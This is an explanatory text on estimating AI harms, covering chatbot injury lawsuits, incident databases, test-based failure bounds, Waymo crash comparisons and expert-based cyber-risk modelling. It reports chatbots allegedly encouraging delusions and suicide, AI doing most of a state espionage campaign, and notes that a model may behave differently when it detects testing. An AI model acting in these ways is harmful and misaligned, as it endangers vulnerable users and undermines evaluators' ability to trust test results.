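In lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, US courts divide causation into two questions. General causation is whether the product can cause this kind of harm at all. Specific causation is whether it did so in the case before the court. Evidence about populations mostly addresses general causation, but some courts also use it for specific causation. If a product multiplies a risk by *RR*, the share of cases among users that wouldn't have happened without it is:

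$$\frac{RR - 1}{RR}$$

A civil claimant usually has to show that the product more likely than not caused the harm. The share passes 50% only when *RR* is above 2. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court rejected claims that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects, partly because the families' experts hadn't shown that it more than doubled the risk.

This rule can leave a lot of harm without a remedy. If heavy chatbot use raised the risk of psychosis by half, the chatbot would cause a third of heavy users' cases, but the chance that it had caused any particular patient's case would also be a third, which is below 50%. With the 1% increase from the earlier example, ChatGPT would cause about 3,200 cases a year, and the chance that it had caused any particular one would be about 1%.

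A chatbot is a more likely cause when the person has a clean medical history, and a less likely one when they have used drugs. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man with substance-induced mania. A chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. A court could reasonably find that the chatbot made his illness worse but didn't cause it.

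Chat logs also give courts a record of what a chatbot wrote and when, which is a kind of evidence they rarely have about a chemical. Nielsen and Osler mention a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. His parents alleged that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach". Logs can't show what a person would have done without the chatbot.

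Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June, as Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and aided suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

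A state that accuses a company of misleading the public usually doesn't have to prove that the product made a particular person ill, which is the hardest part of a private suit. It still needs evidence that the product was less safe than the company claimed. Either side could cite OpenAI's 0.15% figure. A state could argue that the company knew large numbers of suicidal people were relying on ChatGPT. OpenAI could reply, as it said when it published the figure, that distress exists in every society and that a product with more users will have more users in distress.

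## Counting incidents and estimating rare harms

A count of incidents doesn't show which product is more dangerous, because a product with more users will usually have more harmed users. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. But ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so OpenAI would probably rank high even if its products were unusually safe.

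### Dividing a count by use

To compare products, an assessor needs rates instead of counts. Suppose one chatbot injures 30 people over a billion conversations, and a smaller rival injures six over 50 million. The rival causes a fifth as many injuries, but its rate is four times as high (0.12 per million conversations, compared with 0.03).

The rates being compared also have to count the same thing, which is easy to get wrong with driverless cars. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver crashed after 100. A driverless car that hits another car after 100 miles has crashed at the same rate as each of them, but it looks twice as dangerous when compared with a figure of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, therefore counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes.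 In the US in 2022, police records show 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

Definitions of a crash differ too. Companies must report even very minor collisions involving driverless cars to the US government. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Until a rule change in 2025, scraping a car's underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). People rarely call the police about a scrape like that, so comparing all of these reports with police records would make driverless cars look worse than they are.

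### How two databases collect incidents

The AI Incident Database collects public accounts of harm, mostly from the news. Anyone can submit one, and editors decide whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event with actual harm or a near miss, and to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance qualifies, but a wrong answer that nobody relied on usually doesn't. The database records allegations without determining whether each one is true.

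The database groups articles about the same event into a single record. By October 2025, it had 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Counting reports instead of incidents would therefore give a total more than four times as high, dominated by the events with the most press coverage.

Researchers then code the incidents by type and severity. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* describes a scheme in which two people classify each incident independently before a review. Of the 99 incidents given a severity rating, 46 were negligible and six were severe, so a plain total mostly counts small harms. Coding also takes judgement. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and finds recurring ambiguities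 in how to index them.

The OECD's monitor uses AI models instead of editors. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards events that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Another model compares each new case with similar ones already in the monitor and merges any that match.

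This method is fast, but it can count the same event more than once. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A lawsuit covered every few months could therefore add several entries. The OECD also changed its classification method in November 2024 and is still reprocessing older cases, so a jump in the count around that date could come from the change.

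### Why a count can rise as a product gets safer

The number of recorded incidents depends on three things, which Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, try to separate:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm per use} \times \text{share recorded}$$

Suppose use of a chatbot doubles in a year, harm per use falls by a quarter, and the share of cases covered by journalists rises from 10% to 15%. Recorded incidents rise to 2.25 times the earlier number (2 × 0.75 × 1.5), even though the average use has become less harmful. Total harm still rises by half, because the doubling in use outweighs the drop in harm per use.

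Press coverage can even move in the opposite direction from the danger. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites van der Meer and colleagues, who found that news attention per fatal aviation accident rose between 1996 and 2017 as accidents became rarer. With AI, coverage per failure may instead be falling. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that journalists will lose interest in individual AI failures as the technology becomes routine, and that this effect probably outweighs the extra attention AI now gets.

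Abraham and colleagues checked news-based counts against better data, because California requires companies that test driverless cars to report their collisions and mileage. From 2019 to early 2025, the AI Incident Database recorded at most four driverless car incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Allowing for reporting delays hardly helped. News counts were therefore nearly useless for tracking collisions, even though journalists follow driverless cars closely.

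Abraham and colleagues also divided the number of incidents in the database by the miles driven. The count stayed flat while the rate per mile fell, which they take as a sign that growth in driving rather than growing danger explains the number of incidents. But the fall in the rate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274).

Most AI products have no record of use comparable to the miles driven by a car. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the number of stars programmers had given eight deepfake projects on the software site GitHub. Stars indicate how many programmers took an interest in a tool, but they don't measure how many deepfakes it produced, which could be anywhere from ten to ten million.

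Individual records can also represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 described individual cases. Three summarised many cases at once, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users, and the estimated total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. This doesn't show that cases rose from two to more than 10,000, because the 2024 records happened not to include a comparable summary.

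### Estimating the missing cases

If two lists of incidents are independent, their overlap shows roughly how many cases both have missed. Suppose a hospital records 100 injuries involving chatbots, an insurer records 80, and 20 appear on both lists. The hospital has found 20 of the insurer's 80 cases, or a quarter. If it finds a quarter of all cases, the total is 400:

$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{\text{cases on list A} \times \text{cases on list B}}{\text{cases on both}} = \frac{100 \times 80}{20} = 400$$

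The two lists contain 160 different cases between them, so another 240 are missing from both.

The method fails when the lists share a source. If both organisations learned of cases from the same newspapers, 60 cases might appear on both lists, and the estimated total would fall to 133. For this reason, *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* does not estimate the number of missing air accidents. An assessor who compared the AI Incident Database with the OECD's monitor would have the same problem, because both depend on the news.

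Surveys can find cases that no list contains. US road safety officials combined police and insurance data with a national telephone survey, and estimated that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. An assessor can correct for this by dividing the police count by 0.68.

Neither method works well for harms that build up slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone would report. Scaling up the recorded cases won't reveal the missing ones, because they are a different kind of harm.

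### What a clean test result allows

Before release, a developer has no incidents to count and has to rely on tests. A model that gives no dangerous answers in 1,000 independent tests may still have a failure rate above zero, because so few tests can easily miss a rare failure.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing one test is 1 − *p*, and the chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

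$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, if 1,000 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 divided by 1,000, or 0.3%. Over 10 million conversations, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 30,000 failures. The tests can't rule out a number that high, though the true number could also be zero.

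To lower the upper bound to ten failures in 10 million conversations, the developer would need to run three million tests without a failure. A person couldn't read that many answers, so another model would have to grade them. If that grader caught only half of the dangerous answers, the upper bound would double.

### When tests don't resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of real conversations. Suppose a developer tests only short conversations, but a tenth of real ones are long, and the model fails in 5% of those. Ten million conversations would then include a million long ones, with 50,000 failures among them. That exceeds the calculated limit of 30,000, which is valid only if all the conversations are short.

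The tests also have to be independent. If 1,000 tests consist of 50 scenarios, each worded 20 ways, and the model responds to all 20 wordings of a scenario in much the same way, the developer has effectively run about 50 tests. The upper bound is then about 6%, not 0.3%.

A developer can reduce these problems by sampling from users' conversations with an earlier model, if those users have consented. The sample will still miss uses that first appear after release, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

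### Predicting failures too rare to see

Some newer methods get more information from each test than a pass or a fail. A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that got a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that chance for each prompt and studies the prompts where it is highest.

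Suppose, as a simplified example, that the riskiest of 10 prompts has a one in 10 million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the riskiest of 100 has a one in a million chance, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so does the highest risk. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of a million prompts will have a one in 100 chance. The developer could predict this even if none of the first 1,000 prompts had produced a dangerous answer.

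Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. The forecasts depend on new prompts coming from the same mix as the tested ones. They would probably miss a failure that only an unusual phrase triggers if the sample contained nothing like that phrase.

Another approach, importance sampling, tests risky inputs more often than they occur and then corrects for the difference. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is about overdoses. A random sample of 1,000 would probably include none. If the developer instead tests 1,000 conversations about overdoses and finds 20 failures, the failure rate for that topic is 2%. Multiplying by one in 10,000 gives two failures per million conversations overall. This leaves out failures on every other topic, so the developer has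 to know which topics are risky. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared importance sampling with extrapolation on small models and found that importance sampling worked better. Both worked better than ordinary random testing.

### How many miles it takes to prove a car safe

The best-known use of the rule of three is a 2016 report from the research institute RAND. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If nobody dies during the test, the distance needed for 95% confidence is:

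$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1 - 0.0000000109)} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Other goals need far more driving, although injuries need much less than deaths because they are more common:

| Goal, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
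| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Have an 80% chance of proving a true improvement of 20% | 11 billion | 161 million |

With one death, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and with three deaths it rises to about 711 million. These figures come from the Poisson distribution, which describes how counts of rare events vary by chance. Kalra and Paddock used a normal approximation for the two larger goals, and *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this approximation is inaccurate when crashes are few.

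The 11-billion-mile figure also assumes that the cars are only 20% safer. If their true death rate were 80% below the human rate, an exact calculation puts the chance of showing that they are safer within 580 million miles at about 87%. Waymo's driverless mileage grew by roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, judging from the end-of-2025 total in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). At that pace, it would pass 580 million miles around the end of 2027.

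Another objection is that Kalra and Paddock treat the test miles as the only evidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that nobody would put a driverless car on the road without good reasons to trust it, and that the analysis should include those reasons. Including them would reduce the number of test miles needed, but only to the extent that the earlier evidence is reliable.

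Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion was that companies could not prove their cars safe by driving them before release. That still seems right, because Waymo drove most of its miles after it began carrying passengers.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to RAND's 275 million, but Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately. Its evidence is about injuries and airbags:

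| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Over the full distance, Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, and human drivers would have been in about 1,020. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the numbers are about three for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers. Waymo includes every crash, regardless of who was at fault.

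The human rates come from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The human rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, and using Phoenix's rate everywhere would have lowered the estimated reduction from 82% to 66%. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but about 59% of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars appear to have avoided, so an error in that city's human rate would affect the estimate most.

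Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The 32% is a national estimate and may not be right for these cities, but the airbag comparison makes no such correction and also shows a reduction of 82%. The airbag comparison also helps because Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but their airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

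The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. It also includes drunk and exhausted drivers in the human rate. Including them is reasonable for estimating how Waymo changes road safety overall, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a different baseline. Waymo says public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers are too limited to provide one.

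Insurance claims allow a stricter comparison with newer cars, which have better safety equipment. A study of 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Vehicle age therefore explains very little of the gap.

### What outside researchers found

Waymo has an interest in the result, and it chose the outcomes, the human rates and the adjustments. It has made the work easier to check by publishing its methods in peer-reviewed journals and releasing the data, including a list of the crashes it counted.

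IIHS did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but not if someone complained of pain and left the scene. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

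That is a 68% reduction for all such crashes. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's figure. This is good evidence that Waymo didn't get its result by choosing a convenient method, but weaker evidence that the underlying data are accurate, because IIHS also relied on Waymo's crash reports and mileage.

The results for individual cities are less certain. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, but the gap is large enough that neither should be the only measure of safety in that city. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

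IIHS mainly criticizes the federal reporting system, which requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around this by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage. But the mix can mislead readers who treat it as a measure of danger. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Waymo's cars could therefore look unusually prone to these crashes, although they have them at a rate 48% below that of human drivers.

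All these results apply only to the places and conditions in the data. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The cities have no significant snowfall, and Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways.

Waymo also combines miles from different versions of its software, which can hide a recent change. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes over its first 10 million miles, the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles. An assessor who looked at the new version separately would find about 13 injury crashes, compared with about seven for the old version over the same distance.

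## Estimating harm that has not happened yet

Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles, so the company can compare them with human drivers. No such record exists for a harm that hasn't happened, such as an epidemic that someone starts with help from AI. An assessor can still break the harm into steps, estimate how likely each step is from whatever evidence exists, and combine the estimates. Engineers call this probabilistic risk assessment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces the approach to the Reactor Safety Study, which US regulators published in 1975. Reactor disasters were too rare for engineers to estimate their likelihood from past cases, but pumps and valves failed often enough to estimate the chance that a combination of failures would cause a disaster.

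### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

Suppose a hospital uses AI to draft prescriptions, and a pharmacist checks each draft. A fault tree starts with a bad outcome and works back to its causes. Here the outcome is a dangerous dose that gets past the pharmacist. The pharmacist might skip the check (2% of the time) or do it and overlook the error (5%). Either failure is enough, so an OR gate joins them. An AND gate joins the AI's error and the pharmacist's failure, because the outcome needs both. For independent events with probabilities *a* and *b*:

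$$P(\text{either}) = 1 - (1-a)(1-b) \qquad P(\text{both}) = a \times b$$

The pharmacist therefore misses about 7% of dangerous drafts (1 − 0.98 × 0.95). If one draft in 1,000 is dangerous, about 7 dangerous doses get through per 100,000 drafts.

An event tree starts with the first thing that goes wrong and traces what could follow. Of 1,000 dangerous draft prescriptions, the pharmacist stops 930 and misses 70. If a nurse then misses 66% of those, 46 reach a patient. If one in ten of these doses causes a lasting injury, the estimate is about five injuries and 41 patients who recover.

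This calculation treats the pharmacist's lapses as unrelated to the nurse's. In a Bayesian network, the assessor can give them a common cause. Suppose one shift in five is busy. The pharmacist misses 25% of dangerous drafts on busy shifts and 2.5% on others, while the nurse misses 90% and 60%. Their average miss rates are still 7% and 66%, but 57 dangerous drafts in 1,000 now reach a patient instead of 46, because both tend to fail on the same shifts. The assessor can also reason backwards. If a dangerous dose has reached a patient, the chance that the shift was busy rises from 20% to 79%.

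### Scenarios, factors and a baseline

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, combined these tools into a six-step method in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps: choose scenarios, break each into parts, estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators of what AI can do, ask experts how AI would change each part, and combine the answers by simulation.

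To choose scenarios, the assessor lists who might cause harm, whom they might target and how. SaferAI's example lists for cyberattacks give 560 combinations. The assessor drops unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded defence target, and favours kinds of attack that have happened before because they are easier to estimate. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this preference biases the selection against new kinds of attack.

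The assessor then breaks each scenario into four factors:

$$\text{expected annual harm} = \text{actors} \times \text{attempts per actor} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

Assessors usually need to break an attack's chance of success down further, into the steps the attacker has to complete. More detail doesn't always improve the estimate, because an expert may know roughly how often attackers complete a step without knowing how often each method works. If the assessor splits the step into methods, the list will leave some out, and two experts may picture different attacks while answering the same question.

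The next step is to estimate the baseline, which is the expected harm without AI. In an invented scenario, 50 groups without AI each make 4 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $2 million. That makes 200 attempts, 10 successes and $20 million of expected harm per year.

Real baselines come from past incidents, which are poorly recorded. Attackers rarely publicise their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. SaferAI therefore has a specialist review each baseline. To test the review, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities that one specialist was checking, and he objected to all three. This gives some confidence in that reviewer, but accidental errors might be harder to spot than planted ones.

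### Asking experts what AI would change

To estimate future harm, experts need some evidence of what AI can do, and SaferAI calls this evidence a key risk indicator. An uplift trial would provide more direct evidence than a benchmark, but SaferAI uses benchmarks because anyone can run them cheaply on each new model.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method using two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for finding them. An expert looks at one task and imagines an AI model that can reliably do that task and all the easier ones, but nothing harder. The expert then estimates a factor, such as the number of groups that would attempt the attack if they had this model. The expert repeats this for five tasks of increasing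 difficulty, which gives a curve that links benchmark results to harm. One scenario with ten factors requires 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

SaferAI collects these estimates with the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a version of the Delphi method that RAND developed in the 1950s. Each expert first makes estimates alone, so that a confident colleague can't sway them. The group then discusses the estimates and the reasons for them. Afterward, each expert revises their estimates separately, and the assessor combines the results.

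For each quantity, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. An expert might put the chance of success at 7%, with a range of 4% to 15% and 80% confidence. Experts choose the range first and then say how sure they are of it, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. The assessor can turn the answer into a probability distribution that peaks at 7% and has 80% of its area between 4% and 15%.

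A good procedure for estimating harm can't make up for missing knowledge. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of incident records, while biosecurity experts must reason about attacks that have never occurred. The absence of attacks limits estimates of their frequency only loosely. By the rule of three, ten years without an attack would give an upper bound of about 0.3 attacks a year.

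*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study that recruited 272 experts and covered 24 categories of AI risk. An average of 272 answers is steadier than an average of nine, but even a large panel can be wrong if its members share a mistaken assumption.

### Which factor caused the rise

Suppose the experts in the invented scenario expect AI to raise all four factors:

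| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 50 | 60 | 1.20 | 22% |
| Attempts per actor | 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 27% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7% | 1.40 | 40% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.2 million | 1.10 | 11% |
| Expected annual harm | $20 million | $46.2 million | 2.31 | 100% |

Changing the four factors one at a time would add $4 million, $5 million, $8 million and $2 million, for a total of $19 million. The other $7.2 million of the $26.2 million increase comes from multiplying the factors together.

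Logarithms solve this problem by turning multiplication into addition. The logarithms of the four multipliers add up to the logarithm of 2.31, so each factor gets a definite share:

$$\text{share for chance of success} = \frac{\ln 1.40}{\ln 2.31} = \frac{0.336}{0.837} = 40\%$$

In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. Because the factors here are multiplied together, this gives the same result as using logarithms.

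An increase in the number of attacks accounts for 49% of the rise, and a higher success rate accounts for 40%. These shares don't show where a safeguard would work best, because halving any of the four factors would halve the total, even damage per success, which accounts for only 11% of the rise.

### From single values to distributions

Small errors grow when an assessor multiplies estimates. If an attack has ten necessary steps and each has a 90% chance of success, the whole attack has a 35% chance. If the true chance per step is 85%, the attack has a 20% chance, and if it is 95%, the attack has a 60% chance. An error of five percentage points in the estimate for each step can therefore change the result by a factor of almost two.

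In the invented scenario, if all four values with AI are 20% lower than estimated, expected harm is $19 million, slightly less than without AI. If all four are 20% higher, it is $96 million.

Errors in different factors often partly cancel, and a simulation can account for this. Suppose each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 1.5 of the true value, so that the 60 actors could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 90. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each factor from its distribution, multiplies the four values, and repeats this thousands of times. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the totals will fall between about $21 million and $104 million. Multiplying all the low ends and all the high ends together would give a range of $9 million to $234 million, which is too wide because four independent estimates are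 rarely all that far off in the same direction.

The simulated totals average about $52 million, more than the $46.2 million from multiplying the best guesses, because high draws exceed the middle value by more dollars than low draws fall below it.

In each round of the simulation, SaferAI also takes the values for all the factors from one expert's distributions. A pessimist's high estimates therefore stay together, as they should if they reflect one view of how useful AI is to attackers.

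The resulting range shows how uncertain the experts are about *average* annual harm, not how much harm any particular year will bring. Even if every estimate were exactly right, an average of 21 successes a year could mean 15 in one year and 27 in the next.

Experts can also underestimate average harm when a few rare disasters account for much of it. Suppose 99 out of 100 successful attacks cost $1 million each and the other costs $100 million. The average is about $2 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack will estimate $1 million, which halves the estimated risk. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate risks of this kind and recommend modelling the extreme cases separately.

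### What SaferAI's cyber models found

The cyber report covers nine scenarios, ranging from fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of them, the modelled risk was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. It was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could do the hardest benchmark tasks. No single factor explained the increases across the nine scenarios.

Murray and colleagues had people estimate the effect of AI in only one of nine scenarios, ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized companies. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, generated the estimates by simulating five invented experts with different backgrounds. A human specialist then checked these estimates for implausible values.

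Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared. On probabilities, the simulated experts were within 6% of the humans on average and never more than 15% away. On quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, they were often lower, by up to 70%. Because these quantities are multiplied together, two that are each 70% lower make the total 91% lower (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). The humans' estimate of the total increase could therefore be more than ten times the simulated experts'. If the same bias affects the other eight scenarios, their totals are far below what human experts would estimate.

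The human estimates aren't a reliable standard either. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently after overlooking it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The nine experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities.

The two scenarios in which risk did not rise were espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' rationales were that the AI of the time would hinder these attackers more than help them. But part of the fall is probably an artefact, because some baseline estimates had a long tail of high values that raised their averages. The simulated experts' ranges were narrower and more symmetrical, so the average could drop even where the predicted effect of AI was small.

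In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a simulated panel to predict it from the other agents' scores. With the two strongest models, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for a guess based on the average of the other scores. However, the panels' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Predicting one benchmark score from others is much easier than predicting how many criminals will take up a new tool. Fritz also co-wrote the cyber report, so this isn't a fully independent check.

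Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but suggest that the results can help people set priorities, such as which kinds of attack to defend against first. Setting priorities this way also requires care, because a ranking of the nine scenarios depends mostly on simulated experts whose bias may vary between scenarios.

### What has changed since October 2025

SaferAI's estimates for "current" AI are now more than a year old. They assume that the best models could complete 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. Progress was already fast: OpenAI's GPT-4o had completed only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. AI companies have released several generations of stronger models since the estimates were made. Even Opus 4.6, the older model in METR's pilot, is newer than any model in the estimates.

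An assessor can update the estimates for a new model by looking up its benchmark results on the curves the experts have already drawn, without consulting them again. The figures for an AI that can do the hardest tasks are probably closer to today's risk than those for October 2025. But the curves end at those tasks, so once a model can do every task, the benchmark can't measure further improvement and experts have to start again with harder ones.

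Newer evidence also casts doubt on the simulated experts' view that AI would hinder state-sponsored groups. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites a November 2025 investigation by Anthropic into an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic found that AI had carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. This finding doesn't show how much harm the AI added, because a capable group might have run a similar campaign without it.

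The baseline, meaning what attackers do without AI, is also getting harder to measure. As attackers come to use AI routinely, researchers will find fewer recent attacks carried out without it.

### Bands and threshold networks

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses broad bands instead of exact values. Assessors give each scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels. The highest likelihood level covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers odds longer than one in a trillion. A table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

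To estimate a scenario's likelihood, assessors can split it into conditional steps, such as a capability existing, someone misusing it, and the misuse causing harm, and estimate the chance of each. They write down the evidence and assumptions for each scenario. When team members' estimates differ widely, they compare their reasoning and revise their estimates, and the team keeps the highest remaining one.

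Likelihood bands are useful for distinguishing a one-in-ten chance of disaster from a one-in-a-million chance, but less useful for measuring how much AI adds to the risk. If AI raised the chance of a serious attack from 15% to 30%, the likelihood band would stay the same. A team that keeps its members' highest estimate is less likely to overlook a danger, but the highest of several uncertain guesses tends to be too high, especially in a larger team. Two systems could therefore get different ratings only because a larger team assessed one of them.

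In their work on cyber threats, Jackson and colleagues start from the decision a company or government has to make. They propose a Bayesian network that estimates the probability that an AI system has crossed a risk threshold. The network can combine benchmark results with other evidence, and the assessor can revise the probability as new evidence comes in. The network can also include defences, whereas SaferAI's cyber models leave out how defenders might respond to AI. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the idea with fraudulent messages but don't propose a definitive threshold.

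SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but keeps them simple. A more detailed network soon needs more probabilities than anyone can supply. If an outcome depends on five yes-or-no causes, the assessor needs one for each of 32 combinations, and with ten causes there are 1,024. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

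| Approach | What assessors estimate | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's scenarios | Actors, attempts, success and damage | A range of expected annual harm for each scenario | Leaves out scenarios nobody chose |
| Bands | A severity level and a likelihood level | A risk level from 0 to 9 | Can miss a doubling of risk |
| Threshold network | Probabilities for linked causes, including defences | The probability of crossing a threshold | Needs many probabilities that nobody has measured |

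### Whether exact numbers mislead

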